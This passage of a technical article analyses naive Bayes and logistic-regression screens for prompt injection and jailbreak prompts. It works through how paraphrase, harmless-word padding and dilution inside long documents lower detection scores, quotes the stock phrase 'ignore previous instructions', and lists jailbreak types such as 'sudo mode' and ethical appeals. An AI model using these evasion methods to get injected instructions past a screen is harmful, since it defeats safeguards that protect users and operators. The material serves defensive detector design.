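Changing the prior shifts every score by the same amount. A prior of one attack for every 100 harmless prompts subtracts 4.61 from each score and lowers the odds for this prompt to 10 to 1. The ranking of the prompts stays the same, so a developer who sets the threshold by testing doesn't need to adjust the prior.

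### Counting the same evidence three times

Now suppose the three words only ever occur together, in a stock phrase. Once "ignore" has appeared, the other two are certain to appear as well, so they add no information. The phrase is ten times as common in attacks as in harmless prompts, so the correct ratio is 10 and the correct probability is 10 / 11, or 91%.

Naive Bayes still multiplies 10 by 10 by 10, which gives odds of 1,000 to 1, or a 99.9% probability that the prompt is adversarial. One in 11 prompts with this phrase is harmless, but the classifier's figure implies one in 1,001.

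Most words in a prompt depend to some extent on their neighbours, but naive Bayes counts each one as independent evidence. The classifier therefore tends to be overconfident, whether it labels a prompt adversarial or benign. The effect grows with the length of the repeated text, and a jailbreak template that people copy almost word for word may contain hundreds of words.

Adding n-grams makes the overcounting worse. If the program also counts pairs of adjacent words, the three-word phrase produces two more features, "ignore previous" and "previous instructions". If each of these also has a ratio of 10, the phrase gets odds of 100,000 to 1. Character n-grams overlap even more, because a long word contains many of them. They may still be worth using for the reasons in the previous section, but the resulting probabilities will be even less believable.

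### Why the decision can still be right

A classifier that only has to choose between two classes doesn't need accurate probabilities. Domingos and Pazzani describe a case with a 51% true probability of belonging to the first class. If naive Bayes estimates 99%, it is badly wrong about the probability but still picks the more probable class.

They also worked out how much damage a duplicated attribute does. In their example, attributes A and B are identical, C is independent of them, and the two classes are equally common. Let *p* be the probability of the first class given A alone, and *q* its probability given C alone. The best possible classifier picks the first class when

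*q* > 1 − *p*

Naive Bayes counts A twice, so it picks the first class when

*q* > (1 − *p*)² / (*p*² + (1 − *p*)²)

The two rules disagree only when A and C are evidence for opposite classes and the evidence from C is stronger than the evidence from A, but not strong enough to outweigh A counted twice. For instance, if *p* is 0.6, they disagree when *q* is between 0.31 and 0.40. The rules disagree over just under 10% of the full range of *p* and *q* values.

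Domingos and Pazzani then tested naive Bayes on 28 standard data sets, covering subjects such as medical diagnosis, chess endgames and voting records. It was more accurate than a decision-tree program on 19 and less accurate on 9. They also measured how strongly the attributes in each data set depended on each other, and found almost no relation between the average dependence and how accurate naive Bayes was compared with the other methods. The data were tables of attributes, not texts, so the result supports the method in general more than its use on prompts.

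### Ranking and recalibration

A screen rarely uses even odds as its threshold, so it also matters whether the scores rank prompts correctly. They do if the overcounting is uniform. If every piece of evidence came as three linked words, every score would be three times too large, and the ranking would not change.

Naive Bayes can rank prompts in the wrong order when it overcounts evidence more in some than in others. Suppose one prompt contains the three linked words from the worked example, so its true ratio is 10 but naive Bayes gives it 1,000. Another contains two unrelated words with a ratio of 10 each, so its true ratio and its naive Bayes ratio are both 100. At equal priors and a threshold of even odds, the screen correctly flags both. At a threshold of 500 to 1, it flags only the first, although the second is more likely to be an attack. Domingos and Pazzani's results concern which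 class scores higher, so they don't guarantee that prompts will be ranked correctly.

Naive Bayes can rank examples correctly but put the cut-off in the wrong place. Domingos and Pazzani describe a task with 25 yes-or-no features in which an example belongs to the class if at least 8 of them are present. Even after training on every possible combination, naive Bayes wrongly accepts examples with 6 or 7. All 25 features have equal weight, so the score rises with each one present, and moving the cut-off removes the errors. They wrote a version that adds to the score whatever constant gives the highest accuracy on the training data. On a mushroom data set, this raised average accuracy from 93.9% to 96.2%.

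If the system needs believable probabilities, for instance to compare the screen's output with a guard model's, a developer can recalibrate the scores. One common method, Platt scaling, uses labelled prompts that were not in the training set to fit two numbers, *a* and *b*:

calibrated probability = 1 / (1 + e^−(*a* × score + *b*))

The number *a* shrinks or stretches the scores, and *b* shifts them. In the example with the linked words, setting *a* to 1/3 and *b* to 0 turns the score of 6.91 into 2.30, which corresponds to the correct probability of 91%.

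But recalibration applies the same pair of numbers to every prompt. A prompt with a single isolated word of ratio 10 already had the right probability, 91%, but the correction lowers it to 68%. Recalibration makes the probabilities right on average across prompts with similar scores, but not for each prompt. If *a* is positive, it keeps the prompts in the same order, so it can't fix the reversal described above. The correction is valid only for traffic with roughly the same share of attacks as the prompts used to fit it.

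### What an unknown word contributes

Many programs drop any word that is not in the vocabulary, so it adds nothing to the score. A word that never appeared in the training data can still count toward the score if the developer took the vocabulary from a dictionary, used hashing, or reserved one vocabulary entry for all unknown words. Smoothing then gives the word a probability in each class.

In the worked example, both classes have 10,000 tokens, so an unseen word has a probability of 1 / 15,000 in each. The ratio of the two probabilities is 1, so the word has no effect on the score.

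The balance disappears if one class has more text than the other. Suppose the developer collects 40,000 tokens of harmless prompts and keeps the 10,000 tokens of attacks:

P(unseen word | attack) = (0 + 1) / (10,000 + 5,000) = 1 / 15,000

P(unseen word | harmless) = (0 + 1) / (40,000 + 5,000) = 1 / 45,000

The ratio is now 3, so the unseen word counts as evidence of an attack only because the harmless class is larger. The ratios multiply, so ten unseen words give odds of 3¹⁰, or about 59,000 to 1, which is enough to flag an ordinary request in German. If the attack class had more text, unseen words would count as evidence that a prompt was harmless, and disguising familiar words as unknown ones would lower the score.

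A milder form of the same bias affects rare words in the vocabulary. A word that occurs once per 10,000 tokens in both classes should have a ratio of 1, but with these totals its ratio is (2 / 15,000) / (5 / 45,000), or 1.2.

Heavier smoothing reduces the bias but also weakens the signal from informative words. With α at 10, an unseen word's ratio falls from 3 to 1.5, and in the balanced training set the ratio for "ignore" falls from 10 to 5.7. Dropping unknown words or training on equal amounts of text from each class is simpler. A developer who suspects that unknown words really are more common in attacks can measure this by replacing every word that occurs only once in training with the reserved entry, so that the entry's ratio is based on real counts in each class.

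### Multinomial, Bernoulli, complement and Gaussian

The classifier described so far is multinomial naive Bayes. Three other variants share the independence assumption but estimate the probabilities differently.

| Variant | Features | Effect of an absent word |
|---|---|---|
| Multinomial | Word counts | None |
| Bernoulli | Presence flags for the whole vocabulary | Moves the score |
| Complement | Word counts, taken from the other classes | None |
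| Gaussian | Measurements, such as length | Moves the score if the feature is a word count |

Stanford NLP's *The Bernoulli model*, a section of an online textbook, explains that the multinomial and Bernoulli models differ in how they generate a text. The multinomial model generates a word from the vocabulary for each position, while the Bernoulli model marks each word in the vocabulary as present or absent. The Bernoulli model therefore uses the absence of a word as evidence.

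The Bernoulli variant works badly for short prompts because it also counts absent words as evidence. Suppose there are 1,000 training prompts in each class, and 30 different cue words each occur in 99 attacks and 9 harmless prompts. With add-one smoothing over two outcomes, the probability of seeing a given cue word is 100 / 1,002 in attacks and 10 / 1,002 in harmless prompts. Its presence multiplies the odds of an attack by 10, and its absence multiplies them by 902 / 992, or about 0.91. For a one-line attack that contains only one cue word, the odds are 10 × 0.91²⁹, or about 0.6 to 1, so the classifier labels it harmless. A multinomial classifier that gave the same word a ratio of 10 would put the odds at 10 to 1.

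The Bernoulli variant tends to do well with small vocabularies, and the multinomial variant with large ones. A screen usually has a large vocabulary and receives prompts that range from a few words to several pages, so the multinomial variant suits it better.

The multinomial variant's own weakness is that it counts every repetition of a word at full strength. A prompt that uses "ignore" three times gets odds of 1,000 to 1 from that word alone. A developer can avoid this by giving the classifier presence flags instead of counts. This still differs from the Bernoulli variant because absent words contribute nothing to the score. TF-IDF weights can also replace counts and often work, but the score then no longer follows from Bayes' rule.

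Attacks and harmless prompts may also differ in length, which the multinomial variant doesn't use as evidence. *On the Naive Bayes Model for Text Categorization* (Eyheramendy, Lewis and Madigan, 2003) shows that the multinomial model is equivalent to a Poisson model with the added assumption that a text's length is unrelated to its class. In the paper's comparison of four variants, dropping that assumption generally made no difference to performance. Length may matter more for prompts, because jailbreak templates can be much longer than ordinary questions.

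For each class, complement naive Bayes estimates word probabilities from all the texts outside that class. It then picks the class for which those probabilities fit the prompt worst. This helps when there are several classes and some have few examples. With only two classes, everything outside "attack" is "harmless", so the method makes the same comparison as the multinomial variant with equal priors. The method is worth trying if the screen has to separate prompt injections, jailbreaks and harmless prompts.

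Gaussian naive Bayes assumes that each feature follows a bell curve within each class. Word counts don't, because nearly all of them are zero. This variant is better suited to measurements such as the average number of characters per token, described in the previous section.

A classifier can also divide a measurement's range into intervals and treat each interval as a feature, instead of fitting bell curves. Domingos and Pazzani used ten intervals of equal length. On their 28 data sets, average accuracy was 79.1% with intervals and 77.8% with bell curves, a difference too small to show that either is generally better. Intervals are more practical for a screen because the program can look up an interval's likelihood ratio and add its logarithm to the sum, as it does for a word.

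### Logistic regression and small training sets

Logistic regression also scores a prompt by adding up word weights and a constant. In both methods, a word contributes the same amount whatever words surround it. But naive Bayes calculates each word's weight from that word's counts alone, while logistic regression adjusts all the weights together until its probabilities match the training labels as closely as possible.

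Logistic regression removes most of the overcounting by fitting the weights together. If "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" always occur together, their weights should add up to 2.30, the logarithm of 10. Naive Bayes gives each word a weight of 2.30, but logistic regression with the usual penalty on large weights gives each about 0.77 or slightly less, so the phrase gets a probability close to the correct 91%.

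Naive Bayes may need fewer training examples than logistic regression, though. Ng and Jordan (2001) compared the two methods in theory and on data in *On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers*. They show that with unlimited training data, logistic regression makes no more errors than naive Bayes, because it finds the best classifier of this additive form. But logistic regression may need a number of examples proportional to *n*, the number of features, to get close to its lowest error. Under certain conditions, naive Bayes needs a number proportional only to log *n* to get close to its own lowest error, which may be higher.

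The logarithm comes from estimating each probability separately. With *m* training examples, the chance that any one estimate is off by more than a chosen margin is at most about 2e^(−*cm*), where *c* depends on the margin and on how balanced the classes are. With 2*n* estimates, the chance that at least one is off is at most 2*n* times that bound. To keep this chance below a fixed level, *m* only has to grow in proportion to log *n*. Doubling the vocabulary from 5,000 to 10,000 features doubles a requirement proportional to *n* but raises one proportional to log *n* by only 8%.

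Accurate estimates don't guarantee accurate decisions, because small errors in many weights can add up to a large error in the score. Ng and Jordan therefore need further conditions. One is that a fixed share of the features differ between the classes, which keeps most scores well away from the cut-off. Another is that no feature is too rare or too common within a class. Prompts fit these conditions poorly because most words in a large vocabulary are rare, and many have nothing to do with attacks.

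Later theory hasn't removed this difficulty. *Revisiting Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers* (Zheng, Wu and colleagues, 2023) extended the result to more than two classes and to the loss function that logistic regression minimises in practice. The proof uses similar conditions, and the experiments used image features extracted by neural networks.

Ng and Jordan tested the prediction on 15 data sets, none of them made up of documents, and averaged the results over 1,000 random splits of each. Naive Bayes was often ahead when the training set was small, and logistic regression usually caught up with it or overtook it as the training set grew. In a few cases logistic regression never caught up, mostly on small data sets.

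Xue and Titterington (2008), in *Comment on "On Discriminative vs. Generative Classifiers"*, repeated the experiments and concluded that the two-stage pattern "may not be so reliable". They found it in all 8 data sets with continuous features but in only 3 of the 7 with discrete features, which word counts most resemble. In their simulations with continuous data, classifiers that model each class, as naive Bayes does, did best at every training size tried when the data met their assumptions. When the data badly violated those assumptions, logistic regression was generally better, especially with large training sets.

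The theory also leaves out regularisation, the penalty on large weights that developers normally use when training logistic regression on text. Without it, logistic regression has no unique solution when there are more features than examples, which is common for prompts. Ng and Jordan acknowledge that regularisation often improves logistic regression, but treat it as a separate matter.

In a more recent study of text, *Generative or Discriminative?*, Kasa, Gupta and colleagues trained transformers, the type of neural network behind most language models, on nine text-classification tasks with as few as 128 examples. Some of the networks modelled the text as well as the label, as naive Bayes does, and others predicted only the label, as logistic regression does. When data were scarce, two kinds of 12-layer network that modelled the text were ahead, but this pattern did not appear in the smallest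 networks, which had a single layer. A word-count classifier is simpler still and works differently, so these results are weak evidence of how naive Bayes would do on prompts.

A developer with a few hundred labelled attacks therefore has some reason to try naive Bayes first, but no strong reason to expect it to perform better. Both methods train quickly on a set of that size, so it makes sense to train both and compare them on held-out prompts.

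### Cost and explanation

Naive Bayes needs only one pass through the training prompts, because the program can calculate every weight directly from the counts. Logistic regression has to go through them repeatedly as it adjusts its weights. New examples are also easy to add to naive Bayes, since the program can add their counts to the old ones and recalculate the weights.

To score a prompt, the program looks up each word's weight and adds it to a running total, so a 100-word prompt takes about 100 look-ups and 100 additions. An ordinary processor does this in a tiny fraction of a second, whereas large neural models usually need graphics processors. The classifier in the worked example stores only 5,000 weights and a prior, far less than a neural guard model. Once trained, logistic regression needs just as little computation and storage.

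Both methods also let a developer see exactly how each decision was made. The table for the worked example fully explains that prompt's score by showing how much each word added. If the screen blocks a harmless prompt, a developer can list the prompt's words by weight to find the ones responsible. Domingos and Pazzani cite Kononenko's 1990 report that doctors found this kind of classifier intuitive and easy to understand.

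A naive Bayes classifier's word-by-word explanation of its score includes the same overcounting as the score. It lists "ignore", "previous" and "instructions" as three separate reasons, each multiplying the odds by 10, even if the words always occur together and amount to one reason. A reviewer should therefore treat a stock phrase as a single piece of evidence, and should not take a long list of suspicious words as proof of a strong case against a prompt.

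## How rewording and added text lower the score

A naive Bayes score is a sum, so an attacker can lower it by replacing the words that raise it or adding words that reduce it. These changes leave the prompt in plain language, unlike altered spelling or an encoding, and the model behind the screen can still follow its instruction.

### The arithmetic

In the worked example, three words with a likelihood ratio of 10 each gave odds of 1,000 to 1 that the prompt was an attack. If an attacker rewords the prompt, replacing these with three words that are only slightly more common in attacks than in harmless prompts, with a ratio of 1.2 each, the odds fall to 1.2³, or about 1.7 to 1.

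Suppose the attacker keeps the three words and adds seven that are three times as common in harmless prompts as in attacks. Each added word divides the odds that the prompt is an attack by 3, so together they divide the odds by 3⁷, or 2,187.

| Prompt | Calculation | Odds of an attack | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 10³ | 1,000 to 1 | 6.91 |
| Three words paraphrased | 1.2³ | 1.7 to 1 | 0.55 |
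| Seven harmless words added | 10³ × (1/3)⁷ | 0.46 to 1 | −0.78 |
| Paraphrased, one harmless word added | 1.2³ × 1/3 | 0.58 to 1 | −0.55 |

Odds of 1.7 to 1 correspond to a probability of 63%, so the paraphrased prompt gets past any threshold above that. Adding a single harmless word is then enough to bring the odds below 1 to 1.

Adding harmless text can lower an adversarial prompt's score because the classifier treats every word as evidence about the whole prompt. But one hostile sentence makes a prompt adversarial, however much harmless text surrounds it. The classifier also counts linked words as separate evidence, which can help the attacker because each word of a stock phrase from harmless prompts lowers the score again.

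### Good words and synonyms in spam

*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) measured both attacks on a naive Bayes spam filter. It treated filtering as a game in which a spammer gains if a message gets through, but each change to the message reduces that gain. The experiment used 2,412 legitimate messages from a linguistics mailing list and 481 spams. The simulated spammer knew every weight in the filter and could add words or swap words for synonyms from WordNet, a lexical database. The table shows how many of the 481 spams got through at the lowest of three penalties for false alarms.

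| Changes allowed per message | Ordinary naive Bayes | Adversary-aware version |
|---|---|---|
| None | 94 | – |
| 20 added words | 481 | 93 |
| 200 added characters | 477 | 94 |
| 20 synonyms | 408 | 164 |

For each message, the adversary-aware version works out which more obvious spams the spammer would have turned into exactly this text, and adds their probabilities to the probability that the message is spam. This requires the filter to know the spammer's costs and strategy, which Dalvi and colleagues concede is unlikely in practice. The defence was also weaker against synonyms than against added words. The synonym test probably understates the effect of paraphrasing today, because WordNet offers few synonyms per word, whereas a language model can rewrite whole sentences.

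Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, gave the attacker less information. They trained a naive Bayes filter and a logistic regression filter on 500,000 messages that Hotmail users had labelled, and set both to a false-positive rate of 10%. They estimated how many words an attacker would have to add to get half of the blocked spam through.

| How the attacker chose the words | Naive Bayes | Logistic regression |
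|---|---|---|
| From public texts, with no test messages | 112 words | 149 words |
| With a few thousand test messages | 59 words | 20 words |
| With over 60,000 test messages | 29 words | 9 words |

Adding random dictionary words made messages look more like spam, because spammers were already padding their mail with random words. Adding common English words did get messages past naive Bayes, but it took roughly 900 to 1,900 of them. The 112 words in the table were much more common in news articles than in spam.

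Without an attack, logistic regression missed 31% fewer spam messages than naive Bayes. But its strongest harmless word had nearly five times the effect of the strongest in naive Bayes, so an attacker who could find such words needed fewer of them.

Lowd and Meek then tried retraining. They padded the spam in one half of their test messages with words from a list of 1,000, added those messages to the training data with extra copies to increase their influence, and tested on the other half. Before retraining, naive Bayes had blocked 63% less spam when it was padded with quickly found words and 87% less when it was padded with the strongest words. After retraining, the filter blocked at least as much padded spam as it had blocked before the padding was added. The padding in both halves came from the same list, so the test doesn't show how the filter would do against new words.

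Dalvi and colleagues simulated a spammer and a filter that kept adjusting to each other. When the spammer overused certain words, the filter stopped counting them as harmless. The spammer then dropped those words, and after another round of training the filter counted them as harmless again. The filter's results kept swinging between two levels.

### Instructions inside long documents

In indirect prompt injection, the document around the hidden instruction can dilute the score without any effort by the attacker. If the document resembles the harmless training prompts, each of its words changes the score on average by

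Σ P(*w* | harmless) × ln [P(*w* | attack) / P(*w* | harmless)]

where the sum runs over the vocabulary. This quantity is never positive, and it is zero only if both classes use every word equally often. It is the negative of the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a standard measure of how far two probability distributions differ.

Added words can decide the outcome even if each has only a small effect. If the typical word multiplies the odds of an attack by 0.95, 135 words would reduce odds of 1,000 to 1 to about even. A 500-word page would reduce them to more than 100 million to 1 against an attack.

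A document unlike the harmless training prompts can raise or lower the score. For example, contracts are full of orders and prohibitions, so a classifier trained on chat messages might give a high score to a contract that contains no attack.

Adding neutral text also weakens logistic regression on TF-IDF weights, because scikit-learn's default scaling shrinks every weight as a prompt gains more distinct words. If all words have equal weights before scaling, three words get 0.58 each alone but 0.058 each in a prompt of 300 distinct words, so they contribute a tenth as much to the score.

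Neural detectors don't add up word weights as Naive Bayes does, but a surrounding document can lower their scores too. In *Notwithstanding Anything to the Contrary, Ignore All Instructions*, Heimann, Taylor and Jacob (2026) tested eleven neural guard models on attacks, scoring each attack alone and then inside 60 legal contracts. An early Protect AI guard flagged three of four openly worded attacks alone, but only 2% of the contracts that contained those three. The larger version of Meta's Prompt Guard 2 flagged only two of the four alone, but 90% of the contracts that contained those two.

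Both the length and the kind of surrounding text affect the score. In *Confidently Wrong* (2026), a later Protect AI guard gave a harmlessly worded injection a score of 0.523 when the injection appeared alone and 0.070 when it was inside an ordinary document. Meaningless padding of the same length raised the score.

### Scoring short windows

A screen can limit dilution by scoring short stretches of text, called windows, and using the highest score. In the example with a typical ratio of 0.95, a 50-word window that contains the three attack words and 47 words of the document has odds of about 90 to 1, compared with 0.04 to 1 for a 200-word window. The windows should overlap so that a boundary doesn't split the attack. If a new 50-word window starts every 25 words, any passage of up to 26 words fits inside one of them.

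Naive Bayes can score a sliding window of words with very little extra computation. As the window moves forward by one word, the program adds the weight of the word that enters and subtracts the weight of the word that leaves, whereas a neural guard has to process each window from scratch.

Scoring a document in windows causes more false alarms, as does scoring several decoded versions of a prompt. If each window has a 1% chance of a false alarm and the windows are independent, a document with 20 windows has an 18% chance of at least one, though similar windows make the real figure smaller. Keeping the document's rate at 1% would require a rate of about 0.05% per independent window.

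Heimann and colleagues flagged a contract if any window scored above the guard's default threshold. Four of the eleven guards flagged more than 40% of the harmless contracts in both collections, and two flagged every harmless contract in one collection. Those two guards flagged almost any stretch of contract text longer than about 24 tokens, so the number of windows was only part of the problem. *LongPIBench* (2026), a benchmark of prompt injection in long texts, tested existing detectors with several segment sizes and found that none balanced false alarms and misses well.

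*BrowseSafe++* (2026) reported better results on web pages. Its detector, a fine-tuned neural model with 0.8 billion parameters, scored overlapping 512-token windows and used the highest score. With thresholds chosen to limit false alarms on whole pages, it had false-positive rates of 0.8% to 1.2% and F1 scores of 0.90 to 0.98, depending on page format. The detector was trained on pairs of attacked and clean pages from the same benchmark, so its task was easier than that of the ready-made guards.

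A developer can set the naive Bayes threshold using the highest window score from each complete harmless document. Long documents tend to have higher maximum scores because they have more windows, so separate thresholds for short and long texts are worth trying. A higher threshold will miss some attacks that a lower one would catch.

An attacker who expects windows can also mix harmless words into the attack itself. Jorgensen, Zhou and Inge (2008), in *A Multiple Instance Learning Strategy for Combating Good Word Attacks on Spam Filters*, tested a form of logistic regression that scored the two halves of a message separately. They padded half of the spam and adjusted each filter to a precision of 90%. Appending 500 words lowered the split filter's recall from 97% to 67%, and lowered the recall of naive Bayes on whole messages from 98% to 50%. Spreading the words through the message lowered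 the split filter's recall to 51%. Because only half of the spam was padded, a filter that missed almost every padded message would still have a recall near 50%.

### Limiting the effect of a word

Developers can also limit how much any one word changes the score. The simplest way is to record whether a word appears instead of how many times. The spam filter POPFile counted every repetition, and *Blinding POPFile via a single-word attack* (Virus Bulletin, 2006) showed how spammers could exploit this. In the worked example, repeating one harmless word seven times has the same effect as adding seven different ones. SpamBayes ignored repetitions, so this attack would not have worked on it.

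Capping the weights forces the attacker to add more words. If the program raises every ratio below 2/3 to 2/3, the attacker needs 18 harmless words instead of seven to bring odds of 1,000 to 1 below even. The cap also weakens genuine evidence that a prompt is harmless, so the developer must accept more false alarms or raise the threshold.

Stronger regularisation has a similar effect in logistic regression. When Lowd and Meek tried it, attackers needed 60% to 100% more words, but the filter was still easier to defeat than naive Bayes.

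The most extreme cap ignores all evidence that a text is harmless. Jorgensen and colleagues trained logistic regression using only words that indicated spam. Padding had no effect on this filter, but its recall never exceeded 72%. The approach also works poorly on long documents, because the score can only rise as the text gets longer. For example, 38 words with a ratio of 1.2 each produce odds of 1,000 to 1.

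Jorgensen and colleagues got better results by sorting each message's words into three groups (typical of spam, neutral, and typical of legitimate mail) and training a classifier to flag the message if any group looked like spam. Added harmless words mostly ended up in the third group and left the first unchanged. With 500 added words, recall fell from 96% to 93%, but only about a tenth of those words were in the filter's vocabulary. When the attacker knew the vocabulary and added every harmless word in it, the researchers considered all their filters defeated for practical purposes.

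### Adding paraphrases to training

Limiting how much harmless words can lower the score does not help against paraphrase, which removes the suspicious words. A developer can add paraphrased attacks to the training set so that the replacement words get higher ratios, but this works only if attackers keep using the same few replacements.

In the worked example, "ignore" has a ratio of 10 with add-one smoothing because it occurs 99 times in attacks and 9 times in harmless prompts. If every attacker switched to the same synonym and it had the same counts, retraining would give that synonym a ratio of 10 as well. If the attackers instead divided the 99 uses equally among nine synonyms, each of which also occurs 9 times in harmless prompts, each synonym would occur 11 times in attacks and have a ratio of 12/10, or 1.2.

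Collecting more examples of the same kind doesn't stop rewording from lowering the score. Naive Bayes compares how often a word appears in attacks and in ordinary prompts, and each synonym really is only slightly more common in attacks. Word pairs may be more distinctive than single words, but nine alternatives for each of two words produce 81 possible pairs, and each pair needs its own training examples.

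Recent tests give only indirect evidence of how word-count classifiers handle paraphrase. *Beyond Pattern Matching* (2026) reports the closest test, of a detector that relied largely on hand-written text patterns. Of 50 business documents, 30 contained a paraphrased injection. The detector caught 22 of these and wrongly flagged 2 of the 20 harmless documents. It caught all 18 attacks that tried to send data out, change the model's role or misuse a tool, but only 3 of 6 that tried to override instructions and 1 of 6 that asked for the system prompt. With six attacks of each type, these results are rough, but they may mean that some requests are hard to make without particular words. A word-count classifier would then have the same advantage on those attacks.

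### Features based on meaning

A sentence embedding is a list of numbers that a neural network computes from a text. Texts with similar meanings tend to get similar lists, so a paraphrase should change the embedding less than it changes the word counts. Akinrele and Gowda compared logistic regression on embeddings with logistic regression on TF-IDF weights. On one test set from sources outside the training data, macro-F1 was 0.72 with embeddings and 0.50 with TF-IDF. At a false-positive rate of 5%, the embedding classifier caught 41% of attacks and the TF-IDF classifier caught 28%.

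That test measured the effect of changing the data set, not of rewording the same attacks. The ranking reversed on the set whose harmless prompts resembled attacks, where TF-IDF had the highest macro-F1 of all the models. Embeddings also require a neural network to process every prompt, which loses part of the saving in computation that justifies a screen. A short instruction may be lost in a single embedding of a long document, so long documents still need to be split into windows.

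Neural detectors don't necessarily respond to meaning. Heimann and colleagues wrote 504 instructions that expressed five hostile purposes and one harmless purpose in different styles of wording. Adding a stock override phrase raised the average score from the larger version of Prompt Guard 2 by 0.90 on a scale from 0 to 1. Ten of the eleven guards flagged hostile instructions at most 14 percentage points more often than harmless ones. For two general-purpose language models prompted to judge each instruction's target and effect, the differences were 94 and 98 points.

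### Attackers who adapt

Attackers who adapt to a defence have also defeated neural detectors, according to research that Akinrele and Gowda cite. Word-count classifiers are still much more vulnerable, because anyone who knows a naive Bayes classifier's training data and settings can calculate its exact weights, as Lowd and Meek pointed out. If a screen is trained only on public collections of attacks, an attacker already has access to most of that information. Adding private examples from the application's own traffic makes the weights harder to reproduce.

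Attackers can also learn from the screen's decisions. In Lowd and Meek's tests, sending a few thousand test messages roughly halved the number of added words needed to get a message past naive Bayes. An attacker can run such tests on a chat product that shows when a prompt has been blocked, but one who plants text in a web page may never learn the result. A developer can make testing harder by withholding scores and limiting repeated attempts by one account. Adding random errors to the screen's answers helps less, because an attacker can repeat each test and average the results, and the errors also affect ordinary users.

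## Retraining on new attacks, and poisoned training data

Attackers change their wording, so a screen needs new training examples for as long as it is in use. Naive Bayes can learn from them with almost no computation, because each word's weight is calculated directly from its counts. For the same reason, anyone who controls a few of the examples can shift the weights.

### Adding, removing and fading examples

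Adding a newly labelled prompt to a Naive Bayes classifier's counts gives the same weights as training from scratch on all the prompts. An exact update to a logistic regression model requires refitting all its weights.

The table shows how quickly retraining changes a ratio. It starts from the training set in the worked example, which has 10,000 tokens in each class and a vocabulary of 5,000. A new jailbreak template then appears, with a stock phrase that the program counts as a single feature. Each new attack has 20 tokens and contains the phrase once.

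| New labelled attacks | Ratio if no harmless prompt contains the phrase | Ratio if four harmless prompts contain it |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 0.2 |
| 5 | 6.0 | 1.2 |
| 20 | 20 | 4.1 |
| 100 | 89 | 18 |

If ordinary users never write a phrase, five attack examples containing it are enough to make it fairly strong evidence of an attack. If four harmless training prompts contain the phrase, five examples only make it about neutral. The 100 new attacks also change other ratios because they enlarge the attack class. For example, the ratio for "ignore" falls from 10 to 8.8 if none of the new attacks contains that word.

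A hundred near-copies of one template also raise the ratio of every harmless word in it. If "story" occurred 9 times in each class and then appears in all 100 copies, its ratio rises from 1 to 9.7, and ordinary requests for stories score as more suspicious. Developers can avoid this by removing near-duplicates before counting words.

Removing an example is as easy as adding one. If a reviewer finds that a label was wrong, the program subtracts the prompt's counts from one class and adds them to the other, which produces the same model as if the label had been correct from the start. This only works if the developer has kept the prompt or its counts.

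A developer can also let old examples fade by multiplying all the counts by, say, 0.9 each week before adding new ones. An example then loses half its influence in just under seven weeks. But after a year, 99 occurrences of a word would count as only 0.4, so an attacker could reuse a template that the screen once caught easily. Dalvi and colleagues' simulated spammer benefited from similar forgetting. It seems safer to keep a permanent core of known attacks and fade only the examples from recent traffic.

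### How quickly a detector goes stale

Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025), in *JailbreaksOverTime*, collected 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated February to December 2023. They fine-tuned a language model with 3 billion parameters as a detector on the first month of data and left it unchanged. The share of jailbreaks it missed rose from 0.2% to 5.5% over the next nine months. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, it caught 95.8% of jailbreaks over the whole period, while a detector they retrained every week on human labels caught 99.7%.

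The detector did just as well when it retrained on its own verdicts instead of human labels, provided it started with enough human labels. With human labels for only the first week, its recall was 97.3% at a false-positive rate of 0.3%, compared with 99.8% with human labels throughout.

Self-labelling looks riskier for naive Bayes. When Piet and colleagues froze the language model and trained only a classifier on top of it, self-labelling lowered recall from 96.4% to 95.6% at a 1% false-positive rate, while human labels raised it to 99.9%. A word-count classifier resembles that version because it also learns weights for fixed features. Naive Bayes is also overconfident, so keeping only its most confident labels would not reliably remove the wrong ones.

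The data probably made self-labelling look easier than it is. About 3,000 of the jailbreaks were samples from 76 templates on one website, so later weeks repeated much of what the detector had already learned. Piet and colleagues tested the self-labelling detector on two automated attack methods absent from the data, and it caught only 9% of the prompts from one and 12% from the other.

### Jailbreaks of an unfamiliar type

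Hawkins, Pramar and colleagues (2025) tested new types of attack more systematically in *Machine Learning for Detection and Analysis of Novel LLM Jailbreaks*. They combined 1,483 jailbreaks from two collections with 13,735 harmless prompts. To add variety, they translated prompts into Spanish and back and swapped in synonyms. They first tested known types of jailbreak, averaging results over 30 random splits. Extra Trees and LightGBM both combine many decision trees, and BERT is a small neural language model.

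| Features | Classifier | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | Logistic regression | 84.8% | 88.7% |
| TF-IDF | Extra Trees | 95.7% | 96.5% |
| TF-IDF | LightGBM | 93.3% | 94.7% |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | Logistic regression | 81.0% | 83.8% |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | Extra Trees | 73.1% | 82.6% |
| BERT, not fine-tuned | LightGBM | 78.4% | 84.0% |
| BERT, fine-tuned | BERT | 98.3% | 98.4% |

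The experiments did not include naive Bayes. The tree methods did much better than logistic regression with the same TF-IDF features, so those features held information that a simple sum of word weights could not use. Naive Bayes also adds up word weights, so it would probably perform more like logistic regression. Logistic regression's accuracy of 88.7% is weaker than it looks, because if the test sets kept the original mix of about one jailbreak in ten, it wrongly flagged about 11% of the harmless prompts.

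For the second test, Hawkins and colleagues left one type of jailbreak out of training and then tested on it, repeating this for five types. They used only the fine-tuned BERT. It caught all the jailbreaks that told the target model to act as a superior model or to enter an unrestricted "sudo mode". Recall was 96% for role play and for prompts that simulated a jailbreak, and 92% for ethical appeals, which give the target model a moral argument for breaking its rules.

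Those figures may be too optimistic. Other classifiers with just over 80% accuracy had assigned most of the type labels, so the training set probably still contained some jailbreaks of the missing type under another label. Hawkins and colleagues also point out that three of the five types belong to one family, so when one of those three was left out, the detector still trained on closely related types.

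A word-count classifier can recognise a new type of attack only by the words it shares with old types. A new kind of argument about a model's rules, for example, might well use "OpenAI" and "ethical", which were among the most common keywords in the jailbreaks. Naive Bayes lets a developer test with little computation whether shared words are enough, by subtracting one type's counts from the attack class, scoring the prompts of that type, and adding the counts back.

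### Where labels come from

The prompts a deployed screen receives are unlabeled. Labels can come from user reports, a guard model's verdicts or human reviewers.

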